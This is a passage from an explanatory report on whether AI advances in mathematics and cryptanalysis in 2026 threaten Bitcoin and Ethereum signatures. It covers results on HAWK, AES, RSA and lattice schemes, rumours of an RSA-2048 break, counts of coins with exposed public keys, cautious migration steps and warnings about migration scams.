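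On the same episode, Chamath Palihapitiya, the investor who described the raid on Satoshi's wallet, was asked whether Bitcoin was finished. He said he thought its price was capped, and that "eventually it gets hacked and then it goes to zero". According to Stone, he also said that he holds Bitcoin only indirectly, through shares in Digital Currency Group. He would therefore lose money if he were right.

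Palihapitiya said "eventually," so no date could prove him wrong. For the forecast to come true, a fast method of breaking Bitcoin's signatures has to exist, someone has to find it before Bitcoin changes those signatures, and a thief has to use it openly enough to destroy confidence. Even then, the price would reach zero only if holders failed to agree on new rules for the remaining coins, and Palihapitiya gave no reason to expect that they would fail.

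### From hundreds of theorems to one particular problem

The October dispute depends on Lindell's argument that skill at proving theorems does not show skill at this problem. A simple way to test the argument is to estimate the chance that a practical method for ordinary computers exists, then multiply it by the chance that, if it exists, somebody finds it in time to do damage. The product is the chance of a break.

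OpenAI's results should raise the second number considerably, because a model solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it can search through mathematics faster than any group of people.

The results change the first number much less. OpenAI's model could succeed on a conjecture by proving it or by finding a counterexample, so in most cases there was something to find. The elliptic-curve problem would threaten Bitcoin only if a fast method of solving it exists, and if none exists, even the best mathematician will not find one. The overturned conjectures on Drake's list are a reason to trust experts a little less about what is impossible, but they concern other problems.

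As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a practical method exists, and used to think there was a 2% chance of anyone finding it within the next few years if it did. The chance of a break was 0.2%. After October, they might raise the 2% to 50%, which makes the chance of a break 5%, or 25 times higher. However capable the models become, it can't go above 10% unless the person also changes their mind about whether the method exists. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the method exists should keep their estimate of a break below 1%.

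By this reasoning, Drake and Lindell can both be right. A break may still be unlikely even if the danger grew many times over in a week, as Drake felt it had.

The inference is also weak because the model could succeed anywhere on a long list. It failed on most of its 4,000 problems and solved those that happened to suit it. A thief would have to solve this one problem, because no other leads to the coins. Partial success would also be worth little to a thief. More than a quarter of OpenAI's results settled only special cases, which is respectable in mathematics. But a method that worked for a few peculiar private keys, or that made the search a thousand times faster, would leave almost every coin safe, even though it would alarm cryptographers.

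A model's record against actual cryptographic systems would be better evidence than its record on theorems, and in September Pimpale argued that AI was making progress against those systems too. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had discovered new attacks on two algorithms. Finding such attacks involves looking for weaknesses that a system's designers missed, which is the activity Drake fears. But these attacks were on other algorithms, so their relevance to secp256k1 depends on how similar the underlying mathematics is.

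### What a 5% chance would justify

Qureshi's 95% is a personal judgement, and Roberts gives no calculation behind it and no period to which it applies. The other 5% could include any outcome that isn't totally fine, including problems milder than a break of ECDSA within months. Still, the number is a useful example of how someone can expect the sceptics to be right and prepare anyway.

If 5% is the chance of losing everything to a break, and preparing would prevent half of the loss, then preparation is worth up to 2.5% of the value at stake. A holder with $100,000 in bitcoin could sensibly spend up to $2,500 on it. For a whole network, writing and testing new signature software should cost far less than 2.5% of the value of all its coins. At a cost of 0.1%, the work would be worth doing if the chance of a break were above 0.2%. Someone who thinks Qureshi's 5% is ten times too high would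 still put the chance at 0.5%, so they should also want the work done.

By the same arithmetic, moving coins in a hurry can be riskier than waiting. Suppose only a tenth of the 5% risk falls within the next few months, and a holder who hurries has a 1% chance of losing the coins through a mistake. Hurrying then removes a risk of at most 0.5% and adds one of 1%. Moving more slowly, with a test payment first, could reduce the overall risk instead. This is why Drake, who sounded the alarm, and Buterin, who urged caution, could both tell people not to rush.

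A known weakness of such arguments is that if the possible loss is large enough, even a made-up probability appears to justify any expense. Developers who spend a year on one remote threat are also not working on others. The argument therefore holds only if the preparation takes modest resources and would work in the case that people fear. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a network that replaced ECDSA with a scheme that AI could also break would have wasted the effort.

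FintecDaily's editors would wait longer. They recommended that large holders reduce their exposure in order of priority and that the industry include AI mathematics among the threats it plans for, but they thought discussion of moving the whole network could wait until proof appeared. The damage could come before the proof, however, because the first sign might be a theft that passed for an ordinary payment. If the network began its upgrade only after someone recognised the theft, it would still need years to finish.

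## What other AI results of 2026 showed about cryptography

Between July and November 2026, AI models weakened a proposed signature scheme, made old RSA keys easier to attack, and found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. People in the crypto industry took several of these results as signs that Bitcoin could be next, but none of the published results made it easier to recover a secp256k1 private key.

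### HAWK and the age of an algorithm

On 28 July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, and it had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

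HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but had left open whether an attacker could find one. Two copies of the model worked on the idea together. After the first rejected it as infeasible, the second made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

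For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on one server. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The designers had known about the attack since June. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026).

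The attack does not directly affect secp256k1, which does not use lattices. Anthropic said the attack was specific to HAWK and did not affect other lattice schemes. CoinDesk made the same point in July and added that HAWK was not among the schemes Bitcoin would move to.

The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. If someone found a shortcut that did the same to secp256k1, recovering a private key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs used earlier to test Drake's definition of a break would then need about five hours per key. Nobody has found such a shortcut, but the HAWK result shows that a single insight can weaken a scheme this much even after experts have examined and passed it.

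HAWK was young, though, and young schemes often fail. Anthropic recalled that SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Elliptic curves have had about forty years of scrutiny, so a closer comparison is the model's second result, on AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key, which NIST adopted in 2001. Full AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible to obtain in practice. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the two results were "very different in quality".

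Anthropic's follow-up experiments roughly fit the same pattern. The model improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than tenfold. Some blockchains use Poseidon in privacy and scaling systems. The model did far better against LEA, a less well-known cipher for small devices. The attack it found on a 13-round version of LEA runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full 24-round cipher is unaffected.

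This is mildly reassuring for secp256k1, which is old and heavily studied. But the pattern comes from a handful of results that Anthropic published in July, and stronger models had appeared by late November. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that language models' abilities would level off, and wrote that a year earlier the models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

According to Anthropic, the model found its improved AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A Bitcoin thief would not face that delay, because they could test a suspected private key in a fraction of a second by computing its public key and checking whether it matches.

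### Where the US government's curves came from

The announcement of 16 October concerned the history of the standard elliptic curves that NIST published for ECDSA in 2000. The standard used a number called a seed to generate each curve, and anyone could hash the seed with SHA-1 and derive one of the curve's constants from the result. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds and never explained them.

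That silence made people suspicious. The hash prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but the agency could in principle have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The best-known innocent explanation was that an NSA mathematician had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgotten the exact words. Amateur investigators searched for the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

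Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a phrase. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) dates the seeds to 1997 and 1998. Valsorda verified the claim by writing his own version of the procedure, which produced the published seeds. The bounty tripled to $36,864 because Anthropic's researchers gave it to charity.

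The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not work out why the others were left out. Omitting about half the seeds still leaves far less room for a hidden choice than people had feared, and Valsorda thinks the discovery strengthens confidence in the curves.

The search behind this result was far smaller than a search for a secp256k1 private key would be, a difference Wissner-Gross overlooked in taking the result as a sign of attacks to come. A year has about 32 million seconds, so once a researcher has guessed which generator the NSA used, a computer can quickly try every starting time in several years. A secp256k1 private key is one of nearly 2²⁵⁶ numbers, and a well-made wallet doesn't use the clock to pick it. Claude's achievement was to guess correctly what somebody had done in the 1990s, which took less than half an hour according to EconoTimes'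 *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026).

Bitcoin uses none of these curves, and its own curve, secp256k1, has no unexplained seed. Pete Kim, who leads Coinbase's wallet business, suggested that fear of an NSA backdoor was a large part of why Bitcoin and Ethereum preferred it. Nicolas Bacca, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, posted "Checkmate Satoshi" and then had to explain that he was joking. EconoTimes points out that the discovery doesn't reveal why Satoshi chose the curve. For holders, the discovery is slightly good news if it is relevant to ECDSA at all.

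### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true at once, and the hypothesis was that any method for solving it needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments lost their support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The P versus NP problem remains open.

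Cryptographers had never based ECDSA on this hypothesis. They assume directly that the elliptic-curve problem is hard, so the refutation has no direct bearing on secp256k1. It does add another overturned belief of the kind Drake had listed earlier in October.

### Cheaper attacks on old RSA keys

In early November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to attack 1,024-bit keys in RSA, a decades-old cryptographic system, with less computation than before. One method forges signatures made with the keys, and another factors the keys themselves. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

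Two factoring records had already been broken in September, 16 days apart. The second was RSA-896, an 896-bit number set as a public challenge. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running at once. Claude made an old mathematical method run well on powerful hardware, which helps an attacker only when the key is already almost small enough to factor. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, concluded that ordinary computers still could not factor a 2,048-bit key.

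Bitcoin's 256-bit keys are generally considered harder to break than the 1,024-bit RSA keys now at risk, even though they are shorter. RSA needs very long keys because mathematicians know methods for factoring that are much faster than trying every possibility. Those methods have not carried over to elliptic curves like secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. By the usual conversion, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key, and the DeepMind results did not affect even 2,048-bit RSA keys. Bitcoin's keys also depend on a different mathematical problem from RSA's.

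### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published the most important result for cryptographers, a set of papers on a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems. Two of NIST's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Organisations around the world had begun moving to these standards because they were supposed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

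The lattices in these standards have extra structure, which keeps the keys short. An AI model found an algorithm that exploits this structure in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. As a result, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He had wondered for years why the standards took the risk of using them. Less structured lattices remain unbroken and would have given an algorithm less to exploit, but they need larger keys.

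For now the attack is useless in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that includes Matthew Green and Dan Boneh, described the computation it needs against today's standards as "galactic", a term for algorithms that overtake their rivals only on problems too large for anyone ever to meet. *Anthropic's Cryptography Breakthrough Doesn't Touch Bitcoin* (Stone, 2026) reports the panel's finding that even the older attacks, which nobody could carry out in practice, would take far less computing power than the new one. Anthropic had also found no faster attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers.

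Even so, the panel expected the attack to improve. It also said that lengthening keys, the usual remedy, would add security more slowly than the standards' designers had expected if done in one particular way. The panel advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level and standardise more schemes based on other mathematics.

None of this affects the signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use now, which do not involve lattices. The new attack also needs a large quantum computer, and anyone who had one could use Shor's algorithm to recover secp256k1 private keys with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

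*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a Coinbase blog post that reached the same conclusion. Coinbase wrote that the research "does not affect the signatures Bitcoin or Ethereum use today" and does not target the hash-based signatures that developers are considering for future upgrades. Neither kind of signature relies on the mathematical problems behind the lattice standards, which supports Coinbase's claim. The company was less reassuring about the longer term. It wrote that confidence in a cryptographic scheme comes from years of attempts to break it, and that AI could significantly shorten that process.

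The papers matter to Bitcoin's future because ML-DSA is one of the obvious candidates to replace ECDSA. Less than two months after Buterin warned about lattices, an AI had damaged their theoretical security, though not yet the practical security he was talking about.

The title of the main paper became public before the paper did. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, was among those told about the work in advance, and he posted a hash of the title on X so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. The hash function worked correctly, but a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess it, and a paper title is much easier to guess than a public key.

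### Did RSA-2048 fall?

The lattice papers followed about two weeks of rumours that an AI company had found something far more damaging to cryptography. On 25 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that, according to several sources, OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. The running time of such a method would grow no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. If the method were also fast in practice, it would break RSA, even with longer keys.

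Aaronson stressed that he could not confirm this. A few days later, he compared the situation to hearing meowing from a bag. He was "almost certain that a cat is in there", by which he meant the lattice result. Others told him that the bag also held venomous snakes and live Ebola, a reference to rumours that the labs were holding back something immediately dangerous. He had no specific information about those rumours but could not entirely dismiss them.

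Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, wrote that the rumour very likely came from six mathematics papers by AI agents, which Google Research had published on the day of Aaronson's post. Some of the papers were about factoring and related problems, but Guillemet wrote that they "didn't break anything". According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the factoring paper proves how long the best existing method takes, without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses needed. It does not make the method faster. Another paper deals with discrete logarithms in a kind of number system that cryptographers had already abandoned and that secp256k1 doesn't use.

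Guillemet was right about the papers, but the dates don't fit his theory about the rumour. BigGo Finance also quotes Andrew Curran, who follows the AI companies closely, as saying that people had been talking about a cryptographic breakthrough for about ten days. The talk would therefore have started around 16 November, the day the 21 cryptographers received their briefing on the lattice results. A leak from people who knew about those results, garbled as it spread, would explain much of what followed. It may not explain everything, because nobody outside the companies knows what else they had.

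The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported on 25 November that it had found no public confirmation of a fast factoring method at either company. The story still grew over the following weekend, when Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, the version that protects much of the web. Peter Shor, whose algorithm would break RSA on a quantum computer, said he could find no real evidence of a fast method for ordinary computers.

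On Monday 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said its experts were "intensively reviewing claims" of a break. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a warning from the agency that RSA may have been cracked. The agency had not endorsed the claim by reviewing it, and a national security office could hardly ignore one this serious. Members of the panel of cryptographers later called some of the online speculation "flat out wrong".

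*Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that by 5 December nobody had produced a factored 2,048-bit key and no lab had announced a break. On 2 December, US agencies had warned about AI discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they did not name an algorithm.

One claim in the rumours, that an AI company was withholding an important cryptographic result, proved true. Anthropic had also kept the HAWK attack from the public for more than a month while it informed the designers. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think that published results lag behind private ones, but much less reason to think that the private ones include a break of RSA or ECDSA.

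Aaronson had also noticed that OpenAI's large October release covered many areas of mathematics and computer science but no cryptography, and his sources told him that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic systems. Birch picked up the same point in October, looked for public evidence of progress, and found some, "but not yet where it matters most". The lack of cryptography in OpenAI's release is weak evidence of a secret break, because the company may have withheld attacks, but the model may also have tried and failed, or nobody may have given it such problems.

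In November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settles a famous question about how hard certain algebraic formulas are to compute. OpenAI promptly released its own proof, which it said it had obtained by 6 November. Curran used this to make a better argument, that if one company had found a way to break encryption, the other very likely had it too. The example supports the idea that one company would struggle to keep such a discovery to itself, but it isn't evidence that either had made one.

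A break of RSA-2048 would have been far worse news for Bitcoin holders than anything published in October, even though it would not have broken Bitcoin's signatures, which don't depend on factoring. RSA and elliptic curves have both survived decades of attacks, and that record is much of the reason people trust secp256k1. If an AI found a fast way to break one of them on ordinary computers, the failure of human attacks on the other would be much weaker evidence that it is secure.

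The episode also showed that such discoveries are hard to handle well. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce that it exists, keep the details secret and give the world time to move to something safer. Aaronson thought that Anthropic, whose attack threatened nobody immediately, should have published as soon as the rumours began. The two recommendations suit different cases, and outsiders could not tell during those two weeks which one applied. Yu's approach would be hard to apply to Bitcoin, because users would need years to replace their signatures and every rival lab would learn from the announcement alone that there was an attack to find.

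## Which coins are exposed and what their holders can do

A thief using a mathematical break to steal a coin would first need its public key, and most coins' public keys have never appeared on the blockchain. In October 2026, about 6.26 million bitcoins, or 31% of those issued, were exposed, meaning anyone could already read their public keys. Stone relays this count from Rafael Schultze-Kraft, co-founder of the analytics firm Glassnode. The share was 24.8% in early 2021.

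### How a public key becomes visible

The ledger records a condition for spending each bitcoin. In Bitcoin's first years, software often wrote the owner's public key directly into that condition. Coins still in this format show their public keys, as do coins at Taproot addresses, which begin with "bc1p". Bitcoin introduced Taproot in 2021 to improve privacy and efficiency.

The other common address types, which begin with "1", "3" or "bc1q", contain only a hash. The owner's first payment from such an address reveals the public key. Any coins left there after that payment, or sent there later, are exposed.

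Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, published in May, calls exposure by address type "structural" and exposure by reuse "operational". The firm has published three counts this year:

| 2026 | All exposed coins | Through address reuse | Through address type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 6.04 million (30.2%) | 4.12 million | 1.92 million |
| October | 6.26 million (about 31%) | 4.33 million | 1.94 million |
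| 10 November | 7.12 million (35.4%) | about 5.19 million | about 1.93 million |

The October parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. The November parts follow from percentages in *Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026). Address reuse exposed 25.8% of the supply, which leaves 9.6% for address type.

Nearly all of the growth came from address reuse, and much of it from exchanges. Exchanges' reused addresses held about 8% of all bitcoins in May and 11.6% in November. But a rise of 860,000 coins within weeks may partly reflect a change in how analysts classify addresses. *Quantum sunset economics* (2026), a working paper, raised its estimate from 25.3% to 35.3% of supply between two versions only because it reclassified nearly two million coins at addresses that hide a short script, which may contain several public keys.

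Other estimates fall in the same range. Presidio Bitcoin (2026) estimated about 6.5 million in April, and EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 6 million from the investment firm Bernstein. "About a third" is as precise as the evidence allows. None of these figures measures how likely theft is.

### Satoshi's coins

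About 1.71 million of the coins exposed by address type are very old, and Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, probably mined most of them. Arkham's *Top BTC Holders* (2026) attributes 1.096 million bitcoins, then worth around $70 billion, to Nakamoto. The attribution is based on a distinctive pattern in some 22,000 early blocks, which suggests that a single miner produced them.

The coins in what people call "Satoshi's wallet" are spread across many private keys, because miners in Bitcoin's early years earned 50 bitcoins per block and the software normally paid each reward to a new key. Lopp, in *Quantum Attack Game Theory*, counts about 1.715 million bitcoins in the old format behind some 34,000 public keys, or about 50 coins each. At one key a week, the speed in Drake's definition of a break, a single computing cluster would need about 650 years to take them all, and a hundred clusters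 would need more than six years.

Drake credited Satoshi's large and conspicuous holdings with shielding smaller investors from the first attacks, according to Wise. They do protect someone with half a bitcoin, because a thief who can recover only one key a week would be unlikely to choose theirs. They offer less protection to an exchange that keeps thousands of coins at one reused address, since a thief would gain far more from that key than from a key to 50 of Satoshi's coins.

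Only someone with the private keys can move old coins to safety, and many of those keys are probably lost. Lopp estimates that about 2.6 million exposed bitcoins, or 13% of the supply, have no owner who can move them, so some developers want the network to freeze such coins.

Some early holders are still active. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *At Least 2,350 Bitcoin Shift From Pre-2011 Holdings Amid Quantum Debate* (2026) reported that at least 2,300 bitcoins from before 2011 had moved within 24 hours, from outputs with visible public keys to addresses that hide them. A careful owner would do this, but the blockchain can't prove that the owner moved the coins. No one had reported a theft.

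### Ethereum accounts

An Ethereum address is also part of a hash of the public key, so an account that has only received money is not exposed. Its first outgoing transaction exposes it, because anyone can calculate the public key from the signature. Project Eleven points out that signatures made outside the blockchain, such as those used to log in to a website or list an item for sale, also expose the account if others can see them. It believes the vast majority of accounts have revealed their public keys.

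The bigger difference is how easily holders can move to a new address. A Bitcoin wallet can easily use a new one for every payment, but an Ethereum user keeps one account for years and gathers tokens, permissions and control of software on it. Moving to a new account means transferring each of these separately, and some applications may not allow it. Juan Galt, a Bitcoin journalist whom Torpey quotes, wrote that "only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'".

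A fresh account also does not protect coins whose safety depends on other cryptography. Halvorsen reported in *Buterin* (2026) that in December the Ethereum Foundation called a different curve, BN254, insecure and told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments came from, to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash uses proofs based on BN254 to decide who may withdraw, so a thief who could forge a proof would not need any depositor's private key. The advice did not concern secp256k1, the curve used for ordinary Ethereum payments.

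### One transfer from start to finish

Suppose Carla has two Bitcoin addresses of a type that hides the public key. She has paid someone from the first, and a customer later sent 2 more bitcoins to it. The second holds 3 bitcoins from a single payment, and she has never spent from it.

Before the holder moves any coins, anyone can see the balances of both addresses. They can also see the first address's public key, so a thief could start trying to derive the private key today and take as long as necessary. For the second address, they can see only a hash of the public key.

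Carla now pays Ben 1 bitcoin from the second address. A Bitcoin transaction has to spend an earlier payment whole, so hers uses all 3 coins, sending 1 to Ben and returning 2 to her as change. Once her wallet broadcasts the transaction, everyone on the network can read the second address's public key. That key still controls the 3 coins until a miner includes the transaction in a block, which takes about ten minutes on average.

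Afterwards, the public key is on the blockchain permanently. If Carla's wallet sent the change to a new address, as many wallets do by default, the old key no longer controls any coins, and the public key for her 2 coins is again unpublished. If it sent the change back to the second address, she now has two exposed addresses instead of one.

The week-long break that Drake described would take about a thousand times longer than her ten-minute wait, so the coins would have moved long before a thief had the key. If a quantum computer could break the key in nine minutes, the odds would be close to even. Lopp warns that an attacker could also lengthen the wait by flooding the network with transactions that pay higher fees, which might be worthwhile if the victim were moving thousands of coins.

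The public key for the 2 bitcoins at the first address is already visible, so a thief isn't limited to ten minutes to work out the private key, as Fomin notes in *A third of all bitcoins are at risk of being stolen*. Carla can move those coins to a fresh address without revealing anything new. Moving the 3 hidden coins to another hidden address would have been pointless, because it would have exposed their public key for ten minutes and left them no better protected than before.

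### Bunker mode

Drake called for "a controlled mass migration of assets to fresh addresses", beginning with the largest holders. Torpey gives Binance, Robinhood and Tether as examples, and Wise adds Bitfinex and Bitbank. Under Drake's proposal, a large part of the industry would do what Carla should do with her first address.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Create an address that hides its public key and has never signed anything.
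2. Move the exposed coins there and leave them alone.
3. When a payment is unavoidable, send everything that remains to another fresh address, ideally in the same block.

The third step takes one transaction on Bitcoin, because the change can go to a new address. On Ethereum, the remaining balance stays in the old account after a payment, so the owner has to move it with further transactions.

Drake had good reason to start with large companies, because a few of them could do more than millions of small holders and have far better technical staff. In Glassnode's May figures, 85% of the bitcoins it could link to Binance were exposed, as were all of those it could link to Robinhood and Bitfinex. Presidio Bitcoin found that much of the address reuse occurs at a few large custodians, often because one permanent address is simpler to run, and that they could reduce it without changing Bitcoin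 itself. If the exchanges alone had moved their coins out of reused addresses in November, the exposed share of supply would have fallen from 35.4% to 23.8%.

Moving coins to a new Taproot address does not keep the public key hidden, because the key is visible as soon as the coins arrive. Even if an owner has never spent from an address on Bitcoin, its key may have been revealed elsewhere, for example when the owner sold the matching coins on Bitcoin Cash, a network that split from Bitcoin in 2017 and kept the same keys.

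Bunker mode also assumes that hash functions will outlast elliptic curves. Lindell, Coinbase's head of cryptography, disputed that in October, telling his followers that "historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves". He is right about the history, but hashing has held up better for hiding public keys than his remark suggests. The famous failures, of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, let people construct two messages with the same digest. To recover a hidden public key, a thief would have to work backwards from its digest, and nobody has found a practical way to do that even for MD5.

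The protection ends when the owner spends the coins, so if a break took seconds, coins in a bunker would be safe only until they were spent. Drake acknowledged that leaving bunker mode safely would require "post-AI cryptography", meaning signatures that AI cannot break. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum has adopted such signatures for ordinary payments.

### Why Buterin advised against a scramble

Drake said that a rushed migration would do more harm than good. Vitalik Buterin replied that he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks, Stone reports. Holders can lose coins during a migration by sending them to a mistyped address or to a wallet whose backup turns out to be unreadable.

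Moving coins to a new wallet may expose them to a flaw in that wallet. On 31 July Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, told people who had generated a wallet with a COLDCARD Mk3, a hardware wallet, to move their funds as soon as possible. Thieves could take any coins such a wallet received. A holder who had moved coins to one earlier in the year for fear of quantum computers would have exchanged a possible danger for an actual one. Haste was justified in this case because the warning identified a known flaw and the people it affected, whereas in October nobody could identify either for secp256k1.

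Fraud is the other risk. Criminals can use alarm about wallets as a pretext to offer people a "quantum-safe" app, a migration service or an urgent check of their recovery phrase, the list of words from which a wallet can rebuild its private keys. Anyone who learns those words can take everything in the wallet without breaking its cryptography. A real migration never requires owners to tell anyone their recovery phrase or type it into a website.

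Owners of exposed coins who have no deadline can avoid most of these risks by moving slowly. They can set up the new wallet, write down its recovery phrase, erase the wallet, restore it from the phrase and check that the same address appears. This tests the backup without spending from the new address, which would reveal its public key. They can then send a small payment from the exposed address to confirm that coins arrive before moving the rest. Spreading a large sum over several fresh addresses reduces how much an attacker could take by breaking any one of them.

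Holders whose coins have never moved from an address that hides the public key gain nothing from any of this. By Glassnode's November figures, nearly two-thirds of all bitcoins are in this position. Many people who worried about Drake's post were probably already following his advice.

### Coins held by an exchange or a fund

Customers who leave their coins with an exchange have a balance in its books but no private keys, and they cannot choose the address. Whether the coins are exposed therefore depends on how the exchange runs its wallets. In May, Glassnode found that about 5% of Coinbase's labelled coins were exposed, and 85% of Binance's. Among other holders, Fidelity and Cash App were near 2%, Grayscale, which runs Bitcoin funds, was at about 50%, and the fund manager WisdomTree was at 100%. The coins of the US, British and Salvadoran governments showed no exposure.

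Glassnode warns against reading these figures as a ranking of risk. They depend on correctly guessing who owns each address, and they leave out other defences. Many custodians require several private keys to approve a payment. If an address needs three signatures, a thief who takes a week per key needs three weeks, and the custodian might use that time to move the coins if it had any warning. *Quantum sunset economics* tried to account for this but found gaps in the public data, so a count may treat an address with one key and an address with five as equally exposed.

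Coins held by exchanges have also become more exposed. The share with hidden public keys fell from about 55% in 2018 to about 45% in May 2026. Glassnode attributes the decline to the complexity of running exchange wallets and says ordinary address management could reverse it.

After a theft, an exchange customer would have a claim against the exchange, whereas Carla would have no company to claim against. The exchange might cover the loss from its own money, as exchanges have sometimes done after hacks. If the loss were too large, the exchange could fail, and the customer would join its other creditors. An investor in a Bitcoin fund owns shares, not coins, and what the fund would owe after a theft depends on its contracts with its custodian.

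Customers can ask their exchange whether it reuses addresses, or move to one that doesn't. They can also withdraw to their own wallet, but then they are responsible for backups and could make the mistakes Buterin described. For many people, that would be a larger risk than address reuse by the exchange.

### What holders would lose

Stolen coins could not be recovered. Holders of hidden coins would keep them, but those coins might still lose their value, because few people would pay much for a bitcoin while thieves were taking a third of the supply.

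The market is also thin compared with the number of exposed coins. Lopp calculated from the orders on five large exchanges that selling 20,000 bitcoins (then worth about $1.6 billion) at once could halve the price. Those 20,000 are less than a third of one percent of the exposed coins. If the price halved, Carla's 3 bitcoins would lose half their value even though they are hidden.

She would also find it hard to sell. Sending her coins to a buyer or an exchange would reveal their public key. With a slow break she could still do this safely, if she could find a buyer. With a fast one, the coins would be secure only while she kept them, even as their price fell.

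How the damage unfolded would depend on what the thief wanted. In Palihapitiya's scenario, a thief who raids Satoshi's wallet would bet on a falling price through a short sale, borrowing bitcoins, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Lopp describes a similar plan, in which sales of stolen coins push the price down and set off liquidations, the forced closing of trades that others made with borrowed money. The liquidations push the price down further, and the thief buys at the bottom.

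Draining all of Satoshi's holdings would require a method far faster than the one Drake defined. But people watch these coins so closely that a few unexplained payments might be enough to cause a panic. The bet is the weaker part of the plan, because a short position large enough to matter depends on an exchange staying solvent and paying out, and it leaves a record of who made the trade shortly before the crash.

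Roberts relays the opposite scenario from the technology show TBPN, in which a thief with a working method would do better with a series of small thefts that nobody connected than with a massive one, which would destroy the value of the stolen coins. By Lopp's figures, someone with two million stolen bitcoins could sell 4,000 a week for almost ten years. Strategy, a company that accumulates bitcoin, was buying about that many each week in 2026.

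Quiet theft suits a thief who recovers only one key a week and can't rob many people anyway, but the slow pace gives others more time to notice. A custodian that lost coins from well-guarded offline storage could not easily blame an employee who clicked on a bad link. Coins with no living owner would bring no complaint, but moving them attracts attention. When those 2,300 old bitcoins moved in December, the transfers were in the news almost at once. Thefts of modest sums from ordinary people with reused addresses would be the easiest to overlook.

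## How blockchains could replace or back up their signatures

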